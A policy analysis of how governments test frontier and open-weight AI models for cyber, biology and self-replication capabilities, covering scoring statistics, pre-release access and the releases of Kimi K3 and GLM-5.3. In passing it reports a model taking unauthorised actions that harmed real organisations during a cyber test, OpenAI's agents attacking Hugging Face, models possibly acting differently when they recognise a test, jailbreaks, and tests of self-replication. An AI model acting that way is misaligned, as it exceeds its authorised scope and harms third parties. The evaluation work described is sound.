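An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. For example, officials might worry about a criminal gang that wants to break into a hospital's network but has no skilled hackers. The gang would have to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write an exploit, move from the first computer to more valuable ones and avoid being noticed. Testers concentrate on the steps the gang could not manage alone, because an AI model that helps only with the other steps adds little danger.

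They then build tasks that stand in for those steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two kinds of cyberattack task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a computer. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a long sequence of actions on a network that imitates a target. Each task has a difficulty level based on the cybersecurity experience a human would need: one to three years for apprentice level, three to ten for practitioner level, and at least ten for expert level. In biology, most tasks are written questions or laboratory protocols, because carrying out a dangerous experiment to check an answer would itself be a hazard.

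Next, the testers choose the model's tools. A language model only produces text, so they surround it with software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, search the web or split a long job into parts. They also limit how many tokens it can use. These choices strongly affect the results, and an attacker could improve a scaffold too. When UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also needed only about 13 percent as many tokens as before to reach a 25 percent success rate.

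Test scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. On UK AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored only 38 percent, so a model that scores 50 percent has beaten the specialists. For cyber tasks, experts estimate how long each one would take a skilled human. This is cheaper than timing people, but any error in the estimates carries over into claims about the length of task a model can complete.

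Scoring is simple when software can check whether the model found the hidden text, but scoring a protocol requires judgement. UK AISI has AI models grade protocols on a 10-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores.

The testers then calculate the uncertainty. UK AISI normally runs each task 10 times per model, works out a success rate for each task and averages those rates. Its formula is:

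standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

In a hypothetical test of 25 tasks, a model always solves 10, never solves another 10, and solves the other five half the time, so its average is 50 percent. The standard deviation across tasks is about 46 percentage points and the standard error of the average is about 9, so the model's true average on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 percent. Running each task 100 times would barely narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Halving the range would take about four times as many tasks.

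Finally, someone has to judge what the score means for risk. A low success rate can still be a serious risk if attackers can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10 percent of attempts, an attacker who tries 10 times has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Retrying is often quick and easy in software. In a biology laboratory, each attempt may take weeks and use up scarce materials, so the same success rate is less alarming. The risk also depends on things a capability score doesn't measure, such as whether attackers can get the model, how well its safeguards work and how well the targets defend themselves.

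### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's first public analysis of its results covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. It shows the best performance at each point in time and does not name models or companies.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9 percent success, late 2023 | 50 percent, 2025 |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
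| Biology questions | 40 percent below the expert score, 2022 | 60 percent above it, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a human at least an hour | Under 5 percent success, late 2023 | Over 40 percent, mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5 percent success, early 2023 | Over 60 percent, summer 2025 |

In 2025, UK AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks. Full attacks were much harder. The institute published results for the first three of the nine flags in one of its cyber ranges. Models increasingly captured the easiest of the three but seldom the other two. At that stage, skill at separate tasks was a poor guide to whether a model could carry out a long attack alone.

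In biology, experts scored 38 percent and the best model about 61 percent, which is 60 percent higher in relative terms. The lead was larger on questions about why a biology experiment had gone wrong, where experts scored 44 percent and the best models about 83 percent, or almost 90 percent higher. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. They could also find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

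Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer described them as almost five times likelier to succeed, but odds are not probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 percent of the AI group succeeded, a rate 2.7 times as high and still a large effect.

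UK AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second result is weaker evidence that the model caused the success, because more determined novices may have asked it more questions.

The autonomy tests cover software work and self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. The self-replication figures come from 11 simplified tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but much worse at copying themselves and keeping their access. UK AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in real conditions.

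Cyber ability may be growing faster than the Trends Report indicated. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, cited UK AISI tests published in May, which found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most of the latest models were well above that trend. The Trends Report had estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months, as an upper bound. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times longer at the older rate and 5.3 times longer at the newer one. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and may use different standards of success. But a government that planned its defences around the older figure should probably assume it has less time.

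### Access before release

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), which uses CAISI's former name. Both companies agreed to provide major new models before and after release. By the time three more developers signed in May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

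The British arrangements are voluntary too. UK AISI usually sends its requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. It sometimes gets a pre-release version, or one whose safeguards differ from the public version's. It often cannot fine-tune the model, although someone who stole the weights could. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the two institutes documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

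Neither institute needs an agreement to test an open-weight model, as in the joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese one.

The public learns only part of what the institutes find. UK AISI withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. It also left model names out of the Trends Report to show general trends rather than compare developers. Both choices are reasonable, but they make it harder for outside scientists to judge whether the tests were good enough. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies know the details of the White House's unpublished testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what officials may disclose about a model they have reviewed.

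In September 2026, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to its new Mythos 5.1 model. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

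On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October, the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times (2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

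Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. But news that UK AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 had broken by 9 September, so the delay for that model was at least a month. Mythos Preview was announced after six weeks of internal use, and on that schedule a month's delay could use up most of the warning that early access provides.

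### The Commons committee's report

Five weeks after the reversal, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined how much Britain could rely on such cooperation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised UK AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

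Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange in which a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that might yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested the models before launch. The release was not necessarily reckless, since UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its Trends Report. If any jailbreak were enough to block a release, none of those systems could have been released, so the government would need a standard for how serious a weakness must be to justify blocking one.

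The lack of such a standard is the first of ten gaps the committee lists. Seven of them affect what the government can learn about a model or what it can conclude from a test:

- The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, so a test score does not by itself require anyone to act.
- The government has no statutory power to obtain access to a model.
- Nobody has to verify a company's safety claims independently.
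- Controls on training, containment and internal use are insufficient, so a dangerous model could be in use before officials know about it.
- Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
- They do not have to report incidents.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The gap in verification extends beyond Britain. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests run by companies or by assessors they choose. This overlooks testing by UK AISI and CAISI, although companies also decide whether those two institutes get early access.

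Giving UK AISI legal powers could damage the trust that makes companies cooperate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten UK AISI's standing as an independent technical body. This is a good reason to keep UK AISI out of enforcement, but a separate regulator could require access and then ask it to run the tests. Companies would still have a reason to help, because UK AISI finds weaknesses that they can fix before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has identified dozens.

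A harder problem is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A company with many British customers might well comply. But in September, such a power would have forced Anthropic to choose between the demands of the British and American governments, and the American government could probably do it more harm. Bills before Congress would make testing compulsory in the United States but would not by themselves give Britain access.

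Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest it help set standards for British firms that test AI and do more research on verification and on tracing the actions of AI agents. This work would keep the institute useful if it lost access again, but would not show the government what a new model could do.

### What a score can miss

A capable model can score low if the testers used poor tools or too little computing power, or if the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Inspecting the records of failed attempts can reveal some of these problems, but not all.

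A high benchmark score can also mislead, because it may not predict real harm. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its controlled tasks leave out delays, costs and the difficulty of making a model work in a real operation. Studies in which people use a model to attempt a realistic task provide better evidence but are slow, so it makes sense to run the quicker tests on every model and save the human studies for those with worrying scores.

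Testing can also cause harm directly. In nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Finding a capability and ruling one out

One genuine success can show that a model has a capability. If the model breaks into a test computer, the testers mainly have to check that it did not find the answer online or exploit a mistake in the test. To rule the capability out, they would have to show that nobody could get the model to do it with other prompts, better tools or a larger budget.

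Repeated failure at a single task proves little. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence and for large *n*.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |

UK AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at each task. Its averages are much more reliable than ten attempts would allow because they cover many tasks, but a government may care about one particular task, such as breaking into a certain kind of control system. Even a success rate of 0.3 percent could be dangerous if failed attempts have little consequence. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

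These calculations apply only to the prompts and tools in the test. UK AISI's work on safeguards shows how much results can depend on the testers' effort. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A team that stopped after six hours would have missed the jailbreak in the second system.

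Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a new model can carry out a certain attack, and that their test would reveal the ability 70 percent of the time if the model had it. A verified success would show that the model has the ability, but a failed attempt would lower the probability only from 50 to 23 percent. To bring it below 5 percent, the test would have to detect the ability about 95 percent of the time, and testers rarely know their detection rate well enough to be sure of that.

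Testers can get stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability by making the task easier. UK AISI has two versions of its test for finding plasmid sequences. The easy version provides the database references for the sequences, while the hard one requires the model to work out which sequences it needs. A model that fails the easy version with good tools and no safeguards in the way probably cannot do the hard one. Testers can also give the model expert hints or fine-tune it for the task, if the developer allows this.

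Even a strong case that a model lacks a dangerous capability holds only for a limited time. Developers update models after release, and outside programmers build better scaffolds for them. In late 2024, the best of these scaffolds achieved an average success rate on a standard software engineering test almost 40 percent higher than that of the leading model with a basic scaffold. New models also reduce the safety margin. If today's best model can complete cyber tasks only a quarter as long as an attack requires, and that length doubles every five months, a new model could reach the required length in 10 months.

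## Open-weight models and open-source development

When a company finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. None of these steps affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so its developer can act on a worrying test result only before publishing the weights.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but few meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires developers to share their code and a detailed account of the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with such an account.

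The label also covers activities that differ in ways that matter for monitoring. A known company may publish the weights of a large model. Anyone can then make derivative models by training it further, merging it with others or compressing it. Loose groups of academics and volunteers build small tools and agent software, which lets a model run commands and carry out long tasks.

| | Large model from a known company | Derivative model | Small tool or agent software |
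|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report a danger | The company, its staff or outside testers | The maker, who may be anonymous, or a user | Contributors and users |
| Who could test it | Government institutes and others with enough hardware | Anyone, but there are too many to test them all | Anyone with the expertise, though biology may need a laboratory |
| When | Before the weights come out, if the company first offers the model as a service | After someone uploads it, or never if the maker keeps it private | As soon as the code is public, sometimes before the tool works well |
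| What could still be done | Delay the weights, or prepare defences if they are already out | Remove public copies and prepare defences | Ask the maintainers for changes, remove public copies and prepare defences |

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model in the meantime and released their results on 23 July in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

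One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24.4 percent. K3 never reached the highest stage, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

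The institutes also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

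UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. They cautioned that their simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

News coverage concentrated on the gap between K3 and its American rivals. The averages are the right figures for judging which country is ahead, but the single success in ten attempts is more worrying for a small company with poor security, because an attacker with the weights can keep trying. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

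The comparison probably overstates the difference in what a criminal could use. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Testing before the weights were released also limited what the institutes could learn. Because of the way K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to test the model more fully once the weights were released, when everyone else would also be able to download them.

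Even if the results had been much worse, neither institute could have ordered Moonshot to wait, and defenders would have had little more than a weekend to prepare. Moonshot published the weights as promised but under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. It also released tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

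A licence will not stop criminals from misusing an open-weight model, though it may influence companies that have lawyers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot AI tried to limit a new model's hacking ability before releasing its weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The company announced the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

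Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's scores, including one for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

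| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal of security data | 90.5 percent |

The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the new hacking ability evidently came from training unrelated to security. To remove the rest, a developer might have to give up much of the model's skill at ordinary programming.

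These scores are not comparable with the institutes' results because the tasks are different. K3 scored about 33 percent on Moonshot's test and 32 percent on ExploitBench, but that similarity is a coincidence. The 81 percent for K3.1 Pro therefore does not show that it is ahead of the American models that averaged 76.2 percent.

Outsiders could not check Moonshot's figures when the company announced them, because the weights were not yet available and the test was private. They can now run their own tests on the released model, but they still need Moonshot's tasks to reproduce the 81 percent, and the version trained on the security data to measure the effect of removing that data. Someone with the weights could also train the model on security material and perhaps restore some of the lost skill, although a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters requires a lot of expensive hardware.

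Moonshot's justification, according to Maier, is that open weights should not extend the frontier of cyber ability. The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code rarely reviewed for security, and that capabilities should spread gradually.

A published rule of this kind is better than none, and few developers have released a comparison with and without the dangerous data. The rule's weakness is that it depends entirely on what closed developers have done. Each time one of them releases a better hacking model, the rule allows Moonshot to publish a more dangerous one a few months later. The closed model's developer can still monitor and block users, but Moonshot cannot after it publishes the weights.

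### How far open weights trail closed models

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that did as well on the same test and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched.

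The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag appears to be longer for cyberattack capabilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber ability, based on GLM-5.3.

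| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the best open model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

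Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests may measure the gap more accurately.

All of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag would have been about six weeks longer for a model like Claude Mythos Preview if counted from the start of internal use. Officials with early access to closed models therefore have more warning than the published estimates suggest.

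It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and a trend fitted to past releases does not account for a sudden jump by a closed developer. UK AISI warned that its own estimate did not show whether open models would repeat the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

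In August, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 24.4 percent about two months earlier. The institutes obtained the same score for the older model, which is some reason to trust the newer score. If the newer score is accurate, Z.ai closed more than half the gap to July's leading American models with a single release.

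Price matters too, because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Claude run, though the DeepSeek model is less capable at hacking.

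### Derivative models

Once a model's weights are public, many people besides the original developer can change it. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models. Very few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most of these are probably derivatives. The figure is over a year old and excludes models on other sites and derivatives that their makers kept private.

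No institute could test 200,000 models, which would take one tester about 800 years at one working day each. Download counts are a poor guide to which models matter, since some of the ten most downloaded text models in 2025 were around 400 times larger than others.

Test results for the original model may not hold for its derivatives, because later training can change those results in several ways. The simplest is to train the model to stop refusing requests, which UK AISI says people with the weights can often do easily.

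Later training can also add skill. The best example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training. It solved four-fifths of the tasks on the same company test, up from a third for K3, even though Moonshot had taken the security material out. By October, the institutes' July results were a very poor guide to what K3's weights could become. Most people who modify models have far less computing power than Moonshot, but a state or a large criminal group could pay for a good deal of training.

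Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often did not detect the change.

Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them. Someone might merge a derivative that has strong biology skills with one that never refuses requests, although the merged model does not always keep both traits. Compression stores weights less precisely or removes some of them. This usually makes the model slightly less capable but lets more people run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

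Legal thresholds for training compute do not help much with derivatives. Take the hypothetical general model with 400 billion parameters, which required 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 operations

That is two million times less than the original training and about four million times less than California's threshold. A regulator that required reports on modifications this small would have to deal with an enormous number of hobbyists.

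Testing an open-weight model as if someone had already altered it makes more sense than testing each derivative. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. It found that the result was still weaker than its closed model o3. One such test can cover thousands of later derivatives, but only if the testers put in about as much effort as a serious attacker would. They also have to guess what training methods people will have in a year.

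### Small tools and agent software

Small open-source projects are even harder to count. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, recorded nearly 150,000 generative AI projects in 2024, 98 percent more than the year before, according to figures that Özcan and colleagues cite. The number of GitHub contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America also rose sharply. Most of these projects are presumably harmless, and many are probably abandoned or trivial.

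Agent software contains no trained weights, so compute thresholds do not apply to it, but it can change what a model can do. It is also easy to combine with models from other companies. Maier notes that Moonshot ran most of its tests of K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Volunteers who write a better program for planning long tasks could therefore improve dozens of models at once and make earlier tests of those models out of date.

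Often nobody is clearly responsible for reporting dangerous capabilities in an open-source project. The contributors may live in several countries and know each other only by their usernames, and any user can copy the project and remove its safeguards. But open projects usually lack the secret internal phase that makes closed models hard to monitor, so anyone can read the code as the contributors write it. An analyst who follows the right projects might see a dangerous function months before it works reliably.

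### An open-source biology tool

The 2024 proposal for confidential disclosure included a scenario about an open-source biology tool as well as the one about a company's hacking model. As a made-up example of how the scheme would apply, suppose a university group publishes the code and weights of a protein design tool. Months later, a biosecurity researcher discovers that it can produce harmful designs that DNA suppliers' screening software does not recognise.

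The researcher reports this in confidence to the government coordinator, who sends it to the biology working group. Specialists check the finding as far as they can without making anything dangerous, then give DNA suppliers the information needed to update their screening. The coordinator can also contact the university group, which may add safeguards to the next version or stop distributing the tool.

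In the cyber scenario, the company can restrict access to its model while defenders work, but here the tool is already on an unknown number of computers. Only what it can do is still secret, and suddenly withdrawing a popular tool could reveal that by making people ask why it was removed. It may therefore be wiser to update the screening before dealing with the tool. The university group might reasonably object to leaving a dangerous tool online for weeks, but a withdrawal would not affect the copies people already have.

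Patching DNA-screening software has worked before, after the software missed some AI-designed proteins. But patches protect only against people who order DNA from a supplier that screens. The coordinator would have to consider other defences against anyone who can make DNA in their own laboratory.

The weak point in disclosure is that someone must first find the dangerous capability. A company with a large model usually has staff who test it, but a small academic group may have nobody who knows how to look for misuse. This is the usual situation for the most worrying tools, since most of the biological tools that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated as needing action were fully open source.

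### What hosting platforms can see

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub are well placed to detect new models and tools. They record which account uploaded a file and when, how often people download it, and what the uploader wrote about it. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model they started from, which lets the site display each model's derivatives. A platform could also compare weights to find related models that uploaders did not declare.

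This information could help a government institute choose what to test. A derivative deserves more attention than an old translation model if it suddenly becomes popular, is based on a highly capable model and is advertised as not refusing requests. Platforms can also require users to apply for access to a file, or remove it.

Observatories cannot see what happens after someone downloads a model. Download counts do not show how many people use it, since one person may download it 50 times and another may pass a single copy to a thousand others. Observatories also rely on uploaders to describe their models honestly.

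The size of the largest models helps monitors somewhat for now. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes to run, and K3 is also very large. Many users will therefore pay a company to run such a model, and that company can watch for misuse much as Anthropic or OpenAI can. Users who rent computers and install the model themselves get more privacy, because cloud providers normally do not inspect what their customers compute.

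California's SB 53 puts its duties on developers, so a platform that notices something dangerous can decide whether to report it. A reporting duty for platforms would have to be narrow, or they might send the state thousands of harmless models. Such a duty could also drive uploaders to file-sharing networks where nobody keeps useful records. Hugging Face may be reluctant to treat openness as a danger because its business is built on it, but having been the victim of OpenAI's agents gives it a strong interest in security.

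### Openness as an aid to monitoring

The main advantage of open weights for testers is that nobody can refuse them access, the way Anthropic refused UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Universities, foreign governments and individuals can also test an open-weight model without first signing a confidentiality agreement.

Researchers can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. They can fine-tune it to find out what an attacker could make it do, study its inner workings, and repeat someone else's test on exactly the same model, whereas the developer of a closed model may change it between tests without telling anyone. UK AISI lists this stability as a benefit of open weights and says some safety research, including part of its own, requires them.

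In October 2026, Epoch AI, an independent group, measured a dangerous capability and published a specific warning without needing any developer's permission. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders can also use open models directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

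Papadatos's argument is stronger where defence depends on slow organisations, while Delangue's is stronger for a company with skilled engineers, such as his own. The main problem for monitoring, however, is that outsiders can examine the weights thoroughly only after publication, when attackers can do the same. The outsiders' findings help defenders, researchers and the developers of the next model, but come too late to prevent the release.

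Testers can measure what an open-weight model does, but they usually cannot learn what data the developer used. If K3.1 Pro performs poorly on a security task, outsiders cannot tell whether the removal of data caused this or the model never had the skill.

A ban on open weights would leave monitors with only the models that companies choose to show them, while developers in countries without a ban would continue publishing. Testing models thoroughly before releasing their weights would give monitors most of the benefit of openness with less of the risk.

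### The case for staged release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model in stages and base each stage on evidence about the model's risks. A company might first give a new model to selected testers, then offer it to customers through its own service, where it can watch for misuse, and publish the weights only if the results are good enough. If they are not, the company can still restrict access to the model, which it could not do if it had published the weights at the start.

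The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights while it strengthened its safeguards, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

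Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Its new protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only on systems that Z.ai or a willing host controls, and people with the weights can often undo the training. The two weeks probably made Z.ai's own service safer but can have done little to make the downloaded model safer.

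The weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro came out 11 or 12 days after the models were announced. That is enough time for a quick test, as the British and American institutes showed, but not for studies of novices in laboratories or extensive fine-tuning, which would give better evidence. A useful testing period before release would be longer and give testers a version they could fine-tune, and the developer would agree in advance what result would delay the weights.

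A company that delays opening a model may lose users to a rival that doesn't, and Özcan and colleagues concede that another company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that the first would consider too dangerous to open. A delay may therefore achieve little when several companies are about to reach the same capability. It helps much more with the first open model to have a new capability, because defenders then gain the full length of the delay.

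Weights can also leak during the early stages. In March 2023, someone put Meta's first LLaMA model on a file-sharing network about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers. Testers can reduce this risk by using the model on the developer's computers, but this makes the test less thorough.

Advocates of openness also worry about who decides whether a model can be released openly. Commercial pressure will influence a company's judgement of its own model, while a government could favour its domestic companies or keep useful technology from poorer countries. Published criteria and independent testers would reduce both problems, but no common standard yet exists for when a model is safe enough for open release. The EU's code of practice encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users,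 but it does not settle how much risk is acceptable.

Staged release also works only if a developer has something to withhold. It cannot apply to a derivative that an anonymous user makes at home, and it is poorly suited to agent software that volunteers write in public from the start.

### NTIA's plan of 2024

In July 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA published the report on open model weights that President Biden's executive order had requested. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks in three steps to decide when open weights become too dangerous.

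1. **Collect evidence.** The government would do its own research, support outside research, and encourage audits and transparency. It would study closed models too, because their abilities show what open ones may soon be able to do.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare indicators of risk with thresholds set in advance.
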